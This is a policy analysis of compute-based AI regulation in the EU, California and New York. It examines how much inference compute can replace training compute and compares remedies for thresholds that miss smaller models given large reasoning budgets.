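The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025; full text in PPC Land, 2025) explain how developers should count compute. Developers include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment, particularly any used to update its parameters. They also include compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

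Developers can leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments and training reward models, which grade a model's attempts during RL. They can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train a larger model that serves as a teacher in distillation. Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25.

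California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification toward its threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Including RL can make a large difference. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 operations for Grok 4's post-training alone, which equals California's entire threshold.

The Californian definition doesn't mention synthetic data, which could matter for developers who train a new model on an old model's best answers. In the previous section's example, generating 64 answers to each of a million problems took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, and training on the correct ones took 6 × 10^21. The EU guidelines count both amounts, but in California a developer could argue that only the training counts, which is less than 5% of the total. If the developer had used RL instead, generating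 the attempts would be part of the RL run and much harder to leave out.

New York's RAISE Act will soon use almost the same wording as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this provision and a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. A small model that gets much of its ability from a large one can therefore stay below all three thresholds.

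The EU's rules can also miss added compute when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the second company becomes a provider, with its own duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Epoch AI estimated that the RL behind DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% as much compute as pretraining. If another company applied that much RL to a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the total would reach 1.08 × 10^25, but the company would not count as a provider. If the original developer did the same, the model would cross the threshold. California's wording appears to add the original run and the modification together, whoever makes the modification.

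SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework if they have trained a model above the threshold. The framework must define the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses how to measure those levels and when a modified model needs a new report. The law neither requires nor forbids basing the decision about a new report on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. Effective compute would account for a more efficient training method but not for a larger token budget at inference, because raising that budget doesn't change how the model was trained.

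### How much training compute inference can replace

Leaving out deployment matters only if inference compute can substitute for some training compute. In July 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI published the estimate that most later work relies on. They found that, over a limited range, developers could use about one order of magnitude less training compute and get similar performance by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

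Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, turned this work into exchange rates for regulators.

| Type of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100- to 1,000-fold | About 100-fold |
| Mathematics and programming | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

On one benchmark, sampling ten times as many answers and keeping the best one improved the score as much as using five times as much training compute. At that rate, matching a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 27 times as many samples. As with pass@k, this method needs a reliable way to check answers, which is why it saves the most training compute in mathematics and programming.

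The most recent estimate uses reasoning models. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis in August 2026 during a fellowship at MIRI. It combines benchmark results from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It sorts models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and then into eight bands by number of tokens used. Averaging the ten best scores in each combination of bands gives a curve of score against tokens for each band of training compute.

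Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, in line with the 2023 estimate.

The quoted token counts imply a smaller number. Going from 111,300 to 1.6 million tokens is a 14.4-fold increase, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders of magnitude would be 25-fold.

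The smaller model also uses less compute per token. If both groups followed the Chinchilla rule, model size would grow with the square root of training compute, and the smaller models would have 3.2 times fewer parameters. They would need 4.5 times as many operations per answer (14.4 / 3.2). That is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, half the published figure and below the range Villalobos and Atkinson estimated.

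The size of this correction depends on how developers build their models. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ ninefold in training compute, but the larger has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). At that ratio, a 14.4-fold increase in tokens would be a tenfold increase in operations, or 1.0 orders of magnitude. A reasonable reading of the GPQA result is therefore 0.7 to 1.2 orders of magnitude, depending on whether the regulator counts operations or tokens. The width of the bands adds uncertainty, since two models in bands nominally ten times apart could differ by 3-fold to 30-fold.

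### What else differs between the bands

The token counts are totals for a whole run of the benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each run covered them once, the larger models used about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. About 560 tokens is typical of a model that doesn't reason at length, and 8,100 of one that does. The comparison may therefore be between ordinary large models and smaller models trained with RL to reason. If so, some of the pretraining that inference appears to replace is replaced by RL.

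The models also differ in release date. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024, so a model with ten times as much was typically about a year and a half newer. It also benefited from newer data and training methods. Some of the advantage that the curves show for training compute comes from this progress, so closing the gap between two models released on the same day would take less inference.

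Selecting the ten best scores has the opposite effect. The best small models tend to be recent, and many were trained on the output of larger models, so the low-compute bands look better than their training compute alone would explain. A band with many models will also have a higher top-ten average than an equally good band with few.

The two gpt-oss models avoid the problem with dates because OpenAI released them together. Ruiloba Portilla describes charts with low, medium and high reasoning effort, but the stated method for calculating the slopes uses only the low and high settings. The larger model scored higher across token budgets. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more.

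No single exchange rate between training and inference compute fits both benchmarks. The larger model's score generally rose more steeply with inference compute on harder benchmarks, so inference may be a poor substitute for training on the tasks that worry regulators. But two points per model can't show where scores level off. A regulator would also want to compare the small model at high effort with the large model at low effort.

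Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every release period. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, because most of the points at different token counts come from different models. A weak model that uses many tokens can lower the right-hand end of a curve even if every individual model is still improving with more tokens. The data also leave out repeated sampling. AISI tested individual models with much larger token budgets, and some were still improving at 100 million tokens on a simulated network attack.

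### Whether the thresholds still work

Ord argues that inference scaling complicates any rule based on training compute, because a developer or user can improve the performance of a model trained below the threshold by using more inference compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. This assumes that 10,000 times more inference compute can replace 1,000 times more training compute, a somewhat better rate than the 2025 estimates for mathematics and programming.

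A 10,000-fold increase in inference compute isn't expensive for one task. If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens long, the increase brings it to 10 million tokens, the same cap that McFadyen and colleagues used for three of their benchmarks. At $1 per million tokens, that costs $10. Ord expects large increases to appear first on a small number of important tasks, where somebody might pay for even a 100,000-fold increase. A person seeking help with one cyberattack or one weapon fits that description better than a commercial service does.

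For a service with many users, avoiding a threshold by choosing a smaller model and using more inference eventually uses more compute than it saves. In the GPQA example, with Chinchilla-sized models, the larger model needs 3.2 × 10^14 operations per answer and the smaller one 1.5 × 10^15. Choosing the smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 operations in training but adds 1.15 × 10^15 to every answer, so the saving is gone after about 8 billion answers. A service that delivered 100 million answers a day would reach that point in under three months. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that extra inference makes a product harder to scale. This objection applies to popular products but has little force for a model that a few people use intensively.

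Current techniques often stop helping before a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute, as Ord acknowledges. Models above the threshold can use extra inference too, and the strongest systems will probably keep combining large training runs with large inference budgets. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this, because larger models score higher at every inference budget. This is also good evidence that a threshold will include the most capable system at any given time.

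A model below a compute threshold can still be dangerous, even if the models above it are more capable at the same inference budget. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a score of 60. A large model above the compute threshold scores 60 with a small inference budget and 80 with a large one, while a smaller model below the threshold scores 40 and 65. The large model is ahead at both budgets, but the smaller one also passes 60 with the large budget. The threshold has failed if the regulator wants to find every model that can do a particular kind of harm, but not if it only wants to find the leading models.

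The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission treats this as a level that rises over time. A weaker model with a large token budget is less of a problem under that definition, because the leading models can have large budgets too. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, is absolute and includes expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

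People often cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a powerful model that falls below the compute threshold. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap* (2026), puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and notes that it matched o1's reported performance. But o1 also reasoned at length, so extra inference can't by itself explain how DeepSeek caught up. Better training methods are a more likely reason. R1 shows that the threshold can miss a model close to the frontier, but it's poor evidence for the exchange rate between training and inference compute.

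Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed threshold even if inference budgets stay the same. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. After two and a half years at that pace, a developer needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, a reduction comparable to the whole effect of inference in the GPQA data.

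The same article gives the standard defence of thresholds, which is that they filter models for closer scrutiny. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it in advance and an outsider can check it afterwards. A training compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford such large runs. The EU depends on advance estimates, since developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Nobody could make a similar estimate for inference, because users choose how much compute to use after the model is released.

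Defending a compute threshold as a first filter works well against the complaint that it catches harmless models, since closer scrutiny can clear them. The defence is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody examines them. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so the defence is stronger in the EU.

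### Remedies and the measurements they need

Regulators in the EU and California have reasons to revisit their thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the state's definitions. Under SB 53, the department is to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

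| Remedy | What evaluators have to measure |
|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to leave a margin for inference | How much training compute inference can replace on dangerous tasks before scores level off |
| Add inference to the total | The same exchange rate, and the most compute anyone can use on one task |
| Declare inference budgets and test at several | Capability curves on dangerous tasks, up to the largest total budget |
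| Use a capability trigger | Whether a model reaches a stated level on those tasks at a stated budget |
| Use a company-level trigger | Nothing for the trigger itself, but capability curves for the risk assessments that follow |

**Lowering the thresholds** is the only change to the compute rule that keeps all three of the qualities California wants, but the reduction needed could be very large. If inference can replace a factor of 100 in training, the EU's threshold would have to fall to 10^23. The European Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose at that level, and one of its examples above it is a language model with only 600 million parameters. A tenfold reduction is more practical. It would put the threshold at 10^24, which would include DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b but not gpt-oss-20b.

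Ord suggests a second, lower threshold that applies only to models post-trained to use inference heavily. When he proposed it in 2025, this would have separated reasoning models from ordinary ones, but most leading models now reason. Post-training compute isn't a reliable test either. MIRI's governance team has proposed a separate post-training limit of 10^23 operations, as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. R1's RL would exceed that limit and Phi-4-reasoning's would be thousands of times below it, although both models learned to reason at length.

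Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting any inference compute above a baseline into an equivalent amount of training compute and raising the model's total to reflect it. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations has a baseline of 10^11 operations per request but actually uses 10^15. They treat this increase in inference as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, which raises the model's total to 10^26 and puts it over the EU threshold. They describe the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but going from 10^11 to 10^15 is four.

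The baseline is a bigger problem than the slip. A Chinchilla-sized model trained with 10^24 operations has about 90 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^11 operations per token. The baseline is less than the compute needed for a single token, and 10^15 operations are enough for an answer of about 5,500 tokens. Almost any reasoning model writes that much on a hard question, so the rule would multiply the compute figure for nearly all of them by 100. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 10^23, but takes more work. A usable version would need a realistic baseline, such as the typical tokens per task of a non-reasoning model, and different exchange rates for different kinds of task.

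Caparelli Piochi would keep the training threshold unchanged and regulate the inference setting directly. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select for one call to the model, and prove it with signed technical specifications and logs. Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. For high-risk uses, developers would also keep the full reasoning text for auditors. None of this requires new research, and the EU could add it to its code of practice for general-purpose models.

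A limit on each call doesn't limit the whole task. In McFadyen and colleagues' longest tests, one attempt could use almost 1,900 times as many tokens as the limit on reasoning in a single call. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents make hundreds of calls and that tests of single calls don't measure what those calls can achieve together. The declaration should therefore cover tokens per task, and evaluators should report the curve up to that total and whether it is still rising there. Developers can't enforce a limit on open-weight models, since anyone can run them for as long as they like, so evaluators have to choose a budget that a determined user could afford.

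A rule could use a capability trigger, applying to any model that reaches a certain level on tests of dangerous tasks, however the developer trained it. This comes closest to what regulators care about, and Ord notes that the AI Act already allows it through the Commission's power to designate models. According to LexisNexis, though, the Commission gave work on its systemic-risk criteria a low priority for 2026. In California, capability levels apply only to models that have passed 10^26 operations, so they don't cover models below that compute threshold.

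The trigger has to specify an inference budget, or two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In AISI's cyber tests, the best models reached a time horizon of about 14 hours at the larger budget and about 2 hours at the smaller one, so a rule that applied from 8 hours would cover them only at the larger budget. Developers also can't be sure before training whether a model will exceed the capability threshold, and somebody has to pay for testing models that turn out to be harmless. Regulators could use a lower compute threshold to determine which models need the test, then use the results to determine which developers have further duties.

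**Company-level triggers.** Some duties under SB 53 already depend on a company's revenue, and New York has also adopted a revenue-based definition of a large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both laws still apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model. A pure company-level rule would drop that condition and cover all of a large developer's models, including unreleased models and small ones with large inference budgets. Ord thinks this kind of approach may become more attractive if developers use inference to build strong models internally without outsiders knowing. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

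Revenue is easy to verify and doesn't change when a user raises the token budget. But a company-level rule would miss a small firm or individual running somebody else's open-weight model with a very large token budget. Evaluators can cover part of that gap by testing the strongest open-weight models below the training threshold at budgets of tens of millions of tokens, and by repeating the tests when a better scaffold appears.
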